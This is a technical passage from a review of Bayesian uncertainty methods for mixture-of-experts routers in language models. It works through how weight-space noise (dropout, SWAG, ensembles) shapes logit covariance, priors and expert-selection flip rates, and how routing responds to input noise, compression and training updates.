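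*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only when the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it fits the training data too loosely. The thesis also proves that a cooled posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood, so tuning the temperature T is a way of choosing a better model.

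The explanations are compatible, and data augmentation and crude approximation together explain most of the original evidence for the cold posterior effect. The effect still appears in some cases. In *Priors Matter* (2025), agents that learned simple video games did better at lower temperatures, over 50 runs at each setting.

### Pre-trained models under distribution shift

Seligmann and colleagues ran a much larger test of practical value, on six data sets from the WILDS collection. The test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, such as wildlife photographs from new cameras or product reviews by new customers. For five of the tasks, they fine-tuned a pre-trained network. Three of these tasks used convolutional networks, a standard design for images, and two used DistilBERT, a small transformer for text. They tried ensembles of ordinary networks and ensembles of dropout, SWAG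 and other models.

| | Convolutional networks, images | DistilBERT, text |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | Ensembles, especially of SWAG or dropout models | Two variational methods |
| Calibration | Ensembles generally best | SWAG best overall, but underconfident on product reviews |
| Gain from ensembling | Large | None in accuracy, almost none in calibration |

One of the two variational methods was mean-field inference on the last layer. On CIFAR-10, mean-field inference had been further from HMC than any other approximation except a single network. The last-layer version was the more surprising winner because it was no better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning, and on the product reviews it was clearly more overconfident. Dropout and SWAG were less accurate than this method even when restricted to the last layer. Monte Carlo dropout was the least accurate method at spotting toxic comments,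 and none of the other dropout rates tested made it more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning.

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text ensembles failed because every member began near the same pre-trained weights and ended in the same basin. This fits the adapter results described earlier, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the image ensembles also started from one checkpoint, with only their last layers initialised differently, and they improved a lot. Training length was also similar, at 97,000 updates for the wildlife photographs and 84,000 for the comments. Two text tasks and one small transformer are weak evidence about today's language models, but they are a reason not to assume that an ensemble will perform best.

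### Fidelity and usefulness

On current evidence, deep ensembles are much closer to the exact posterior than a single network is, and usually closer than mean-field inference. Sampling around each ensemble member can bring them closer still. Whether SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout are closer than an ensemble depends on the task, and SWAG's intervals can be far too narrow even when its predictions are excellent. Nobody has an HMC reference for a large language model, so we don't know how close any of these methods comes to the exact posterior for routers inside such models.

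The methods rank differently by usefulness than by closeness to the exact posterior. Ensembles are the safest choice for image models, including under distribution shift. For fine-tuned text models, the best method depends on whether accuracy or calibration matters more. HMC itself gave the best accuracy and likelihood on familiar CIFAR-10 images, but the ensemble was better calibrated on those images and far more accurate on corrupted ones.

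Wizgall and colleagues also found that accurately recovering a known posterior did not make a method good at detecting unfamiliar data. They trained each method on white wines and used its epistemic uncertainty to pick out red ones. Among red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, deep ensembles did best, with an AUROC of 0.67. Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.53 and SWAG 0.49, about the same as guessing. The two methods that had recovered the known uncertainties most accurately scored only 0.53 and 0.55.

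## From weight noise to logit noise: what a linear router does to uncertainty

Li and Wicker warn of an undesirable uncertainty profile. They also argue that a sensible prior for the weights is hard to choose because weight noise affects routing decisions indirectly. Li's thesis adds that the approach is inefficient because it uses many uncertain weights to describe a few uncertain logits (61,440 weights for 40 logits in one Granite layer).

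Neither work derives the profile. But a router is a linear function of its weights, so a little algebra gives it exactly.

Li and Wicker also write that weight-space methods ignore uncertainty that remains in the logits and the selection when the weights are fixed. An ordinary router has no such uncertainty, because W and u together determine the logits, uW, and therefore the Top-K selection. This uncertainty exists only in a model that adds noise to the logits or draws experts at random.

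### The covariance of the logits

Let wᵢ be column i of W, which holds the weights of expert i, and let d and e run over the D coordinates of the token vector. If the weights are random and the token is fixed, the covariance of two logits is

Cov(lᵢ, lⱼ) = Σ_d Σ_e u_d u_e Cov(W_di, W_ej) = u Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) uᵀ

Setting i = j gives the variance of one logit. The formula holds for any weight distribution with finite variances. It assumes that u is fixed, which is nearly true in Li's routers because each layer averages over its own weight samples and passes a single vector to the next.

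For 40 experts, the logit covariance has 820 distinct entries. Each is a quadratic function of the token, with coefficients given by the covariance of the weights. The methods described so far differ in those coefficients.

If every weight has independent noise with the same standard deviation s, each logit has variance s²‖u‖² and the logits are uncorrelated. In the architecture Li describes, a normalisation step produces u, so ‖u‖² is close to D for every token, though learned scaling factors change this somewhat. All tokens then get nearly the same logit noise, with a standard deviation of about s√D, whether or not similar tokens appeared in training. This is undesirable because the spread carries almost no information about the token.

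**Dropout.** Li applies the dropout mask to the token vector just before the router, so all the experts share one mask. In *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) describe this kind of noise as correlated weight noise: each row of W is multiplied by its own random factor, with mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p). The covariance is therefore

Cov(lᵢ, lⱼ) = p/(1 − p) · Σ_d u_d² W_di W_dj

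Take a token u = (2, 1), a dropout rate of 0.1, and three experts with weights (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1). The logits are 2, 1.9 and 1. Since p/(1 − p) is 1/9, the first logit has variance 2²/9 = 0.444, and its covariance with the second is (2 × 1.8)/9 = 0.400. The full matrix is:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Expert 2 | 0.400 | 0.361 | 0.011 |
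| Expert 3 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.111 |

The first two logits have a correlation of 0.998. Both experts rely on the first coordinate, so losing it lowers both logits by almost the same amount. Kingma and colleagues mention an earlier method that ignored such dependencies and still worked well as a regulariser during training. A router compares logits, so these dependencies matter a good deal for routing.

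**SWAG.** Let A_k be the difference between the k-th recorded snapshot of the router and the mean, so that uA_k is the shift this snapshot gives to the token's logits. With K snapshots (K does not count experts here) and a variance σ²_di for each weight, Maddox and colleagues' weight covariance turns into the logit covariance

½ diag(Σ_d u_d² σ²_di) + 1/(2(K − 1)) · Σ_k (uA_k)ᵀ(uA_k)

The first term is half the variance the logits would have had if every weight had moved independently. The second is half the covariance of the logits that the snapshots actually produced. SWAG's variance for a logit is the average of these two variances, which can differ greatly.

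The three snapshots from the SWAG section, (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), show how far SWAG's logit noise can differ from the variation across snapshots. The logit of the token (1, 1) is the sum of the two weights, which is 4 in every snapshot, but SWAG gives it a standard deviation of 0.8. For the token (1, −1), the snapshots give logits of −2, 0 and 2, a standard deviation of 2, and SWAG gives 1.6. SWAG's noise is only twice as large for the second token, even though the first token's logit doesn't vary across snapshots at all.

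In an ensemble of M routers, the logit covariance comes from M vectors of deviations from the average logits. These vectors sum to zero, so at most M − 1 of them are independent. With five routers and 40 experts, the covariance for a given token therefore has rank at most 4, and at least 36 independent linear combinations of the logits have zero estimated variance. The ensemble still gives a rough estimate of the spread in the difference between any two experts' logits. If the five routers were independent draws from a Gaussian, the standard error of that estimate would be about 35 per cent.

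### No pocket of doubt between two tokens

There is one limit that no choice of weight covariance can remove. In every weight sample, the logit of u + v is the logit of u plus the logit of v. The standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations, and halving a token halves its standard deviation. Therefore

sd((u + v)/2) ≤ ½ sd(u) + ½ sd(v)

If a logit has a standard deviation of 0.1 for one token and 0.3 for another, it has a standard deviation of at most 0.2 for a token halfway between them. This is because the standard deviation is a seminorm of u, which behaves like a length but can be zero for a nonzero vector, and every seminorm is convex. The gap between two logits is also linear in u, so its standard deviation is convex too.

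A linear router cannot be confident about two groups of tokens and much less confident about the tokens on the straight line between them. Unlike Foong and colleagues' theorem about dropout networks with one hidden layer, this result doesn't require independent weights. It also applies to the exact posterior.

The limit is looser in practice because the midpoint of two normalised tokens is shorter than either token, and normalising it again increases both its length and its standard deviation. For two tokens at an angle θ, this raises the bound by a factor of 1/cos(θ/2), which is 1.15 at 60 degrees and 1.41 at 90 degrees.

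More importantly, the straight line runs through the space of token vectors, and many nonlinear layers lie between the text and that space. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) tested a similar arrangement, a network with a Gaussian on its output weights and all earlier layers fixed. Uncertainty could not rise between two clusters of data when the Gaussian treated the output weights as independent, but it did rise when the Gaussian had a full covariance matrix. The fixed layers had bent the path between the clusters, so inputs in the middle did not map to features halfway between the two groups. A router with a good weight covariance could benefit in the same way, provided that the earlier layers map unfamiliar text to token vectors unlike those of familiar text.

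### The prior in units of logits

Li and Wicker are right that a prior can look harmless on the weights but be absurd on the logits. A common default gives every weight an independent normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With D = 1,536 and coordinates of about unit size, each logit then has a standard deviation of √1,536, or about 39. The largest of 40 expert logits would exceed the second largest by about 16 on average, and a gap of 16 makes the top expert nearly 10 million times as probable as the second. The prior would therefore amount to a strong belief that the router almost always relies on a single expert.

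A logit standard deviation of 1 requires a weight standard deviation of only 0.026, or 0.022 for Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE, which have 2,048 coordinates. The required weight standard deviation is the desired logit standard deviation divided by √D, so a prior that suits one model has to be rescaled for another.

Weight decay implicitly sets a prior on the weights. Li trains the dropout router with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. If the rest of the loss is an average over n examples, this penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(2nλ). For λ = 0.01 and 5,000 training questions, the prior standard deviation is 0.1 for the weights and about 4 for the logits. The prior is also centred on zero, where all experts are equally suitable, although fine-tuning starts from a router that already works. Penalising the distance from the pre-trained weights instead would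 centre the prior on them.

Other methods imply priors that cannot be expressed in logits. Kingma and colleagues show that training with dropout noise and no weight decay matches a variational objective only if the prior is uniform in the logarithm of each weight's size. Under that prior, a weight between 1 and 10 is as plausible as one between 1,000 and 10,000, so the logits have no typical scale. Maddox and colleagues train SWAG with momentum and describe the resulting prior as vague.

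At the right scale, a prior on weights can match a simple prior on logits for each token taken separately. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.026 to the pre-trained weights gives every logit of a normalised token a standard deviation of 1 around its pre-trained value. Li and Wicker choose the same distribution for their logit-space method.

The two priors differ in how they relate tokens. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* by Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) uses the standard result that Gaussian weights in a linear model define a Gaussian process, in which the covariance of the outputs for two inputs is proportional to their dot product. If two tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their logits for the same expert have a prior correlation of 0.9. Evidence about one token therefore also narrows the uncertainty about the other.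 A prior that treats each token's logits separately has no such link, so something else, such as a trained network, has to supply it.

### A covariance that depends on the data

The strongest reply to Li and Wicker is that the exact posterior of a linear model has a sensible profile. In a regression with noise variance 1 and a Gaussian prior with precision λ (one over its variance), the posterior covariance of the weights is

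C = (Σₙ uₙᵀuₙ + λI)⁻¹

where the sum runs over the training inputs. The variance for a new input is uCuᵀ, which is small in directions that the training inputs cover well and large in directions they rarely enter.

Suppose the squared values of 1,000 training inputs sum to 1,000 along the first axis, 10 along the second and 0 along the third, and λ = 1. The posterior variances are then 1/1,001 ≈ 0.001, 1/11 ≈ 0.091 and 1. Suppose also that the fitted weights are 1, 1 and 0. The table gives the standard deviation of the output for a new input of length 1 along each axis.

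| Source of the noise | Common direction | Rare direction | Unseen direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.03 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Equal independent noise, s = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Dropout, p = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Path of SGD, learning rate 0.02, batches of 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ensemble with a shared start, fully trained | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the exact posterior becomes less certain as the input becomes less familiar. Dropout noise is proportional to the fitted weight, so it vanishes for inputs to which the model gives no weight. In the SGD row, gradient noise is proportional to curvature. As the SWAG section showed, the path then ends up equally wide in every direction the data cover, but reaching that width takes about a hundred times as many steps in the rare direction as in the common one. If recording stops early, the spread is smaller for the rare input, when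 it should be larger.

The zeros in the last column have a general cause. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is uᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to the logits. A step of plain SGD therefore changes W only along the token vectors in the batch. If a new token is perpendicular to all of them, no step affects its logits. Every snapshot then gives the token the same logits, and so does every member of Li's ensemble, because the members all start from the same pre-trained weights. The same cause applies in practice, but the effect is less clear-cut because real tokens are seldom exactly perpendicular to the fine-tuning data, optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps, and the diagonal half of SWAG can add some noise in unseen directions.

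Much of the undesirable profile therefore comes from the approximations, not from putting the uncertainty on the weights. Li and Wicker's weight-space baselines are dropout and SWAG, so their experiments don't test a covariance designed to grow in unfamiliar directions.

Fitting such a covariance to a router would be harder than this regression suggests, because a full matrix for all 61,440 weights is too large to store. A common approximation sets Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) = gᵢⱼC, where C is a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix for the inputs and the numbers gᵢⱼ form a 40 × 40 matrix for the experts. The logit covariance is then the scalar uCuᵀ times the expert matrix. The token affects only the overall size of the noise, so the correlation between any two experts' logits is the same for every token.

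Hard selection also makes it difficult to estimate the router's uncertainty from the curvature of the loss. There are no labels for the right expert for each token, so the router learns only from the loss of the whole model. If the router rescales the selected probabilities to sum to one, small changes in a rejected expert's logit don't affect the output, so the curvature of the loss with respect to that logit is zero, apart from any extra term for balancing the load across experts. Under a Gaussian fitted to this curvature, the token provides no evidence about the experts it did not use. That is partly true, since the model never computed their outputs, but the approximation also leaves out what would happen if the logit rose enough to change the selection.

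### Evidence from last layers

Researchers have studied Gaussian noise on a linear layer mostly at the end of a network, where the layer's outputs are the scores for the possible answers. The usual method is a Laplace approximation on the last layer alone, which needs no retraining. Its covariance depends on the prior as well as the data.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse the case of two classes and one logit. If the logit has mean m and variance v, the average probability is approximately

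σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability. With m = 2 and v = 1, this gives 0.84, compared with 0.88 without the noise. If the features grow a hundredfold, the mean becomes 200 and the standard deviation 100. The ordinary network is now practically certain, while the average probability stops at 0.96, because the mean and the standard deviation have grown together. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a bound of this kind holds for any input to a ReLU network as it is scaled up without limit.

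Their experiments confirm the effect. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of similar classes from four image data sets, then tested them on images of random noise multiplied by 100. Ordinary networks had an average confidence of about 99 or 100 per cent on the noise, and the last-layer method reduced this to 51–68 per cent. But it also reduced confidence on genuine test images, from 94–100 per cent to 67–81 per cent.

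This guarantee is of little use to a router, because a normalised token cannot grow a hundredfold, and the ratio of a logit's mean to its standard deviation depends only on the token's direction anyway. The tests on ordinary unfamiliar images are more relevant. In eight comparisons, such as CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the last-layer method raised the AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.028.

The prior also remained a problem. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a wider prior lowers confidence, whether the Laplace approximation covers all the layers or only the last. A prior that is too wide also makes the network underconfident on familiar inputs. They therefore tuned the prior by rewarding high likelihood on familiar images and high entropy on random noise, which requires deciding what the model should be unsure of. They also show that, in a two-way choice, an option's averaged probability is above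 one half exactly when the trained network's probability is, so this kind of noise changes the confidence but never the preferred option.

Gillis and Trappenberg list two weaknesses of the last-layer approach: its Gaussian has a single peak, and it ignores uncertainty about the features. Both would carry over to a router, which takes its token vectors from frozen layers. Gillis and Trappenberg also report that dropout on the last layer alone outperforms an ordinary network but gives only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network or a deep ensemble.

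Newer evidence from Wilson and colleagues is more favourable to last-layer uncertainty. They compared Gaussian uncertainty on the last layer with Gaussian uncertainty on all the weights, using a linear approximation of the network around its trained weights for both. The last-layer version had the better likelihood on seven of nine regression data sets, though most differences were within the variation between runs. On image data sets up to the size of ImageNet, neither version was consistently better. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify film reviews, and used the variance of its predictions to tell right answers from wrong ones. The last-layer version had an AUROC of 0.823 and the full version 0.842, a difference within the noise. The last-layer version took 16 minutes and the full version two and a half hours.

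They conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes mainly from how a network uses its features, and much less from the features themselves. If that is right, a linear layer's weights are a reasonable place to represent uncertainty. But they tested final layers with labelled answers, and a router sits in the middle of a network, where its choices have no labels. Deep ensembles also gave the strongest results on the image tasks where training them was feasible.

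Their sampling method suggests a fix for router ensembles. They add random noise to the trained weights, then train each noisy copy of the linearised model to fit the training data again. For a classifier, this means reproducing the original network's outputs. Training removes the noise only in directions that the data determine. For the same reason, members of a router ensemble would keep some disagreement about unfamiliar tokens if they started from slightly different weights instead of identical ones. The size of that starting noise would act as the prior, so it would have to be on the scale of 0.026, not 1.

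### Drawing logits instead of weights

Li and Wicker also object to the added computation and memory use. In their calculation, each weight sample needs its own pass through the router, so taking 35 samples in each of ten Granite layers adds 2.3 per cent to the model's computation. Storing the extra copies of the routers adds 2.6 per cent to its memory use.

Gaussian noise in a linear layer does not require this. If the weights are Gaussian, so are the logits, and the covariance formula gives their distribution. One can draw the logits directly and never draw a weight matrix. Kingma and colleagues call this local reparameterisation. For independent weights with means μ_di and variances s²_di, the recipe is

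lᵢ = Σ_d u_d μ_di + √(Σ_d u_d² s²_di) · ζᵢ

where ζᵢ is a standard normal number. The first sum is the router's usual output. The second needs one more product of the same size, with the squared token and a table of variances. After that, each further sample costs only 40 random numbers for Granite, compared with 61,440 for a new weight matrix. For ten layers, the extra product takes about 0.6 million multiplications per token, while 35 separate passes take about 21 million. The memory cost falls from 34 extra copies of each router to one.

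This saves less computation when the weights are correlated. SWAG with 20 snapshots needs 21 products, one for each snapshot and one for the variances, but any number of samples can reuse them. For dropout, computing the full logit covariance takes about as much work as 20 passes, and the logit distribution is only approximately Gaussian because a mask has finitely many settings. Dialameh and colleagues apply the same principle to the output of a language model. They convert Gaussian uncertainty about the weights into a Gaussian over the output logits and sample from it with its full covariance. They chose this method because it gave more accurate and better calibrated predictions in earlier comparisons than formulas that avoid sampling.

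Direct sampling gives each token independent noise, as though a different router had processed each one, but the distribution for any single token is still exact. Li's routers would lose nothing, because they average each token's probabilities separately. The difference would matter to a system that had to use one plausible router for a whole text, because the samples lack the correlations between similar tokens that come from their dot products.

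## From logit noise to a selected set of experts

A router ignores any noise that moves all its logits by the same amount. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exp(lᵢ) by exp(c), which cancels in the softmax, and the ranking stays the same. A selection can change only if the noise changes the differences between logits. For experts i and j, the variance of the difference is

Var(lᵢ − lⱼ) = Var(lᵢ) + Var(lⱼ) − 2 Cov(lᵢ, lⱼ)

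Let m be the gap between two experts' average logits and s the standard deviation of the difference between their logits. If the noise is Gaussian, the lower-ranked expert gets the higher logit with probability Φ(−m/s), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below x. This probability is 16 per cent when the gap is one standard deviation, 2 per cent at two and 0.1 per cent at three.

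### Shared noise in the three-expert example

In the previous section's dropout example, the token had logits of 2, 1.9 and 1, and dropout gave the first two a correlation of 0.998. With K = 1, expert 1 runs. The table compares noise that has dropout's covariance with independent noise that has the same three variances, treating both as Gaussian.

| | Dropout covariance | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
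| Total logit variance | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Standard deviation of l₁ − l₂ | 0.075 | 0.90 |
| Chance that expert 2 outscores expert 1 | 9% | 46% |

The total variance is identical, but independent noise reverses the top two logits about five times as often as dropout does. Moving all three logits together has no effect on the selection, and this shared movement accounts for 63 per cent of the variance under dropout but only a third under independent noise.

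In the dropout case, expert 2's weights, (0.9, 0.1), are a weighted average of the other two experts' weights, so its logit always falls between theirs. Whenever expert 2 beats expert 1, expert 3 beats them both. The real masks behave the same way. Nine per cent of them remove the first coordinate and keep the second, which gives logits of 0, 0.11 and 1.11. Another 1 per cent remove both coordinates and leave a three-way tie. Expert 1's replacement is therefore expert 3, which trailed by 1.0. Expert 2 never comes first, although its gap of only 0.1 would have suggested it as the replacement.

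### Margins in trained routers

*L2R* (2026) proposes a new way of scoring experts and compares it with an existing router design, X-MoE. In X-MoE, the gap between the logits of the first and second experts averaged 0.07 and was below 0.2 in 94 per cent of cases.

With a gap of 0.07, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each logit swaps the two experts 16 per cent of the time. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, the scale of Li and Wicker's prior on the logits, swaps them 48 per cent of the time. If a router that selects 8 experts from 40 had the same gap at its cutoff, its selection would change more often than these two experts swap, because a swap in any of the 8 × 32 = 256 pairs of selected and unselected experts would change it.

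Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives a rule for the share of decisions that small noise will change:

flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × average absolute shift in the gap / 2

Here ρ(0) is the density of margins at zero. The rule divides by 2 because only shifts towards the boundary can cause a flip. Felicio derived it for a model's choice of the next token, but the same counting argument applies to the pair of experts at a cutoff. If 70 per cent of margins lie below 0.1, the density there is about 7 per logit unit, so a shift averaging 0.01 flips about 3.5 per cent of decisions. A shift of that size changes the ratio of the two experts' probabilities by only 1 per cent.

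Margins from different routers are hard to compare without knowing how noisy each router's logits are. Multiplying all of a router's weights by ten would widen every margin tenfold, but dropout noise would also grow tenfold, so the flip rate would stay the same. In the tests in *L2R*, the new scoring method raised the average margin from 0.07 to 0.18, but that increase alone doesn't show that its selections flip less often.

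### Averaging before or after the selection

Weight samples that disagree about the experts have to be combined somehow. Li and Wicker state the difficulty as an inequality:

Top-K(E[p]) ≠ E[Top-K(p)]

The left side is the selection made from the average probabilities, and the right side is the share of samples that select each expert. In the example from the background section, one sample gave expert 1 the highest probability and the other gave it to expert 3, but expert 2 had the highest average and was selected. Selecting within each sample before averaging gives experts 1 and 3 a share of one half each and expert 2 a share of zero.

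The better choice depends on losses that the router doesn't estimate. If expert 1 and expert 3 are equally likely to be the right one, and running the wrong one gives a loss of 1, then choosing either has an expected loss of 0.5. If expert 2 has a loss of 0.1 whichever of them is right, it is the best choice, and if its loss is 0.9, it is the worst. The gate probabilities could be the same in both situations, because they are weights for mixing the experts' outputs, not estimates of how well each expert would do alone.

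Selecting separately for each sample keeps the disagreement but costs more to run. If expert i appears in a share πᵢ of the selections, the expected number of different experts across S independent samples is

Σᵢ [1 − (1 − πᵢ)^S]

Suppose seven of a token's eight experts are certain to be selected and five candidates are equally likely to take the last place. With 35 samples, the layer would have to run 12 experts instead of the usual eight. If all eight choices varied across samples, it could end up running all 40.

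Selecting after averaging keeps the number of selected experts at eight, but the layer then passes on one vector computed from one set of experts. The next router gets no information about disagreement among the samples, even if, say, a third of them would have selected a different set. Its own uncertainty covers only its choice of experts for that vector. To carry the disagreement through the network, one would have to run the whole model several times with a different routing sample each time, which is the extra computation that putting uncertainty only on the router was supposed to avoid.

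### Measuring uncertainty about the choice

Li and Wicker use two easily computed measures. Gate entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and logit variance is the sum of the variances of all the expert logits. A more direct measure is the flip rate, the share of weight samples that select a different set of experts from the one selected by the average logits.

One can also use mutual information, which is how much learning the true weights would reduce uncertainty about the selection z:

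I(z; W | u) = H(z | u) − E_W[H(z | u, W)]

Once the weights are fixed, an ordinary router always makes the same selection for a given input, so the second term is zero. The mutual information is then the entropy of the frequencies with which the weight samples select each set. A softer version treats each sample's softmax probabilities as the chances of selecting each expert, which gives the "epistemic" remainder in the entropy formula from the background section.

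The next table applies all five measures to three invented tokens, with two experts and K = 1. Half of the weight samples give the first pair of logits and half give the second.

| | Equally suitable experts | Right expert unknown | Clear choice, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, first half of samples | 1.01, 1.00 | 4, 0 | 6, 2 |
| Logits, second half | 1.00, 1.01 | 0, 4 | 2, −2 |
| Gate entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
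| Logit variance | 0.00005 | 8 | 8 |
| Flip rate | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Mutual information, actual selection (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mutual information, softmax version (bits) | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0 |

Gate entropy can't distinguish a token that suits two experts equally well from one whose right expert is unknown. Neither can the flip rate or the mutual information of the selection, because a hard cutoff can turn a difference of 0.01 into a complete change of expert. Logit variance separates those two tokens, but it gives the unknown case the same score as a token whose best expert is clear but whose logits share noise.

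Only the softmax version of mutual information gets all three right, but it treats the gate probabilities as if exactly one expert were correct, while the router selects several. A token that needs eight experts equally has a gate entropy of 3 bits even when there is no uncertainty about which eight it needs. Equal scores also don't mean that two experts would compute the same thing.

The number of possible selections also makes entropy hard to estimate from a few weight samples. There are 76,904,685 ways to choose 8 experts from 40, so the entropy is 26.2 bits when all sets are equally likely. An entropy estimated from 35 weight samples cannot exceed log₂ 35, or 5.1 bits. If every sample selects a different set, the estimate is 5.1 bits whether the sets differ by one expert or by eight.

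Counting experts separately avoids this. In the example with five candidates for the last place, two random samples select different sets 80 per cent of the time, but they share 7.2 of their 8 experts on average. This average is the sum of πᵢ² over the experts, and a few dozen samples are enough to estimate it well.

The total logit variance is the trace of the covariance matrix, so it adds up only the diagonal entries and leaves out the correlations between similar experts, which are in the off-diagonal ones. Li and Wicker are therefore wrong to say that it includes them. In the three-expert example, two covariance matrices with the same trace had flip rates of 9 and 46 per cent. The measure can still be useful, because a network trained to predict a full covariance matrix may learn better variances.

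Some researchers estimate uncertainty from a single pass through the router. *Uncertainty-Aware Routing for Principled Alignment with MoE Dynamics* (Chen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses router entropy and free energy to align routing with the model's "epistemic state", for example by running more experts for high-energy tokens. It reports better predictions and more distinct experts. Free energy is usually defined as minus the logarithm of Σ exp(lᵢ), so adding the same constant to every logit changes the free energy but not the selection of experts. Such a score may be a good guide to which tokens deserve more computation, but it comes from one setting of the weights, so it can't be used to tell whether other plausible weights would have led to a different selection.

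### How routers respond to input noise

Part of Li and Wicker's motivation is that ordinary routers are brittle. They fine-tuned Granite on science questions, added Gaussian noise to the token vectors just before a layer's attention step, and compared the experts selected with and without the noise. They tested one layer at a time so that changes in early layers would not affect the results for later ones. At their chosen noise level, the least stable layers were 0–1, 5–8, 19–20 and 28–31.

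They later repeated the test on all three models, using only the ten layers in each model where they had replaced the router. In Granite, these were the most fragile layers. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity for the ordinary routers.

| Noise level | Noise relative to token length (Granite) | Granite | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4% | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
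| 0.002 | 8% | 0.922 | 0.924 | 0.918 |
| 0.005 | 20% | 0.650 | 0.614 | 0.712 |
| 0.010 | 39% | 0.422 | 0.532 | 0.624 |

The second column follows from the paper's formula, which sets the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate to the noise level times the average length of a token vector. Granite's token vectors have 1,536 coordinates, so the total length of the noise is about √1,536, or 39, times that standard deviation. The paper describes the noise as small, but if the code matches the formula, a noise level of 0.01 adds noise about 39 per cent as long as the average token vector.

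That weakens the case for brittleness. A similarity of 0.42 means that about three of the eight experts changed, whereas two random selections would have a similarity of about 0.11. A selection that keeps five of its eight experts after such a large disturbance is fairly robust. The top row is better evidence of sensitivity, because noise of 4 per cent replaced about 0.2 experts per decision, so perhaps one selection in five changed. The rounding differences described in the background section are stronger evidence still, since they changed about a tenth of the decisions without any added noise.

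Input noise also tests something other than uncertainty about the weights. If independent noise with standard deviation σ enters the router directly, the logit covariance is

Cov(lᵢ, lⱼ) = σ² wᵢ · wⱼ

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two experts' weight vectors. Experts with similar weights move together, much as they do under dropout. This covariance depends on the fitted weights and the size of the noise, and says nothing about how well the training data determined those weights. A router could be completely stable under input noise and still have learned the wrong choice from too few examples.

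### Flips across many layers

Modest flip rates accumulate across layers. If each of Granite's 32 layers independently had a 9 per cent chance of changing its selection, 95 per cent of tokens would change experts in at least one layer.

In practice, flips tend to cluster in certain tokens. When Ma and colleagues compared two programs running Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10 per cent of routing decisions differed. If flips were independent across the model's 48 layers, only 0.6 per cent of tokens would have kept the same experts in every layer, but 6 per cent did. Some tokens are evidently harder to disturb than others, and a flip in one layer also changes the vectors that later routers receive.

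*Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (Gu, 2026) measured how much of a disturbance's effect passes through the routers. The disturbance was simulated compression, which stored the model's attention memory at 4 bits per number and left the router's own arithmetic unchanged. Gu ran OLMoE, a small open MoE model, with and without compression, forcing it to use either the original or the disturbed expert selections. Compression raised the prediction loss, and about 31 per cent of the increase came from the changed selections (43 per cent on a held-out set of texts). Tokens whose experts had changed in some earlier layer but not in the last one accounted for 55 per cent of that effect, which a measurement at only the last router would have missed.

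Updates to the weights have similar effects. *PR2* (2026) uses "router drift" to describe a model sending the same text to different experts after a training step. Drift is closer to the difference between two weight samples than rounding errors are, because the weights have changed. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) notes that expert selection is linked to both the mismatch between programs and the use of text from older weights, which makes an approximation behind the training updates more likely to fail. One remedy, available as an option in the training system *Miles v0.1* (2026), is to record the experts selected when the model generates text and reuse them during training. However, *PR2* notes that training then may not reach the experts that an updated router would have selected.

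### Whether a flip matters

At an exact tie, the selected expert i and the rejected expert j have the same logit and so the same weight g in the output. Swapping them changes the layer's output by

g (Eⱼ(u) − Eᵢ(u))

A flip therefore has little effect on the layer's output if the expert at the cutoff has little weight or if the two experts compute nearly the same thing. Neither the margin nor the flip rate measures the difference between the experts.

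In early MoE research, *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller et al., 2021) assigned tokens to experts by a hash, a fixed formula that ignores context and isn't learned. The resulting models were competitive with ones that had learned routers, which gave some reason to think that exact selections might not matter much. But those experts had trained under the fixed assignment from the start, so the result doesn't show that a finished model would work as well if its assignment were changed.

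Evidence from trained models suggests that most routing changes do little harm. When Felicio compressed two MoE models, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, to 4 bits, changes in routing accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the cases where the model's preferred next token changed. A changed token is also not necessarily worse. In a model without experts, Felicio found two compression methods that changed nearly the same number of tokens on a set of mathematics problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

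The distribution of router scores helps to explain why so many flips have little effect. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, averaged the gate probabilities of Qwen3-30B-A3B by rank. The average probability fell by 3.9 percentage points from the first expert to the fifth, but by less than 1.5 from the fifth to the thirty-second. The model selects eight experts, so the cutoff falls where neighbouring experts have similar probabilities. Running half the usual number of experts barely changed the accuracy of five models when each gave its single most likely answer.

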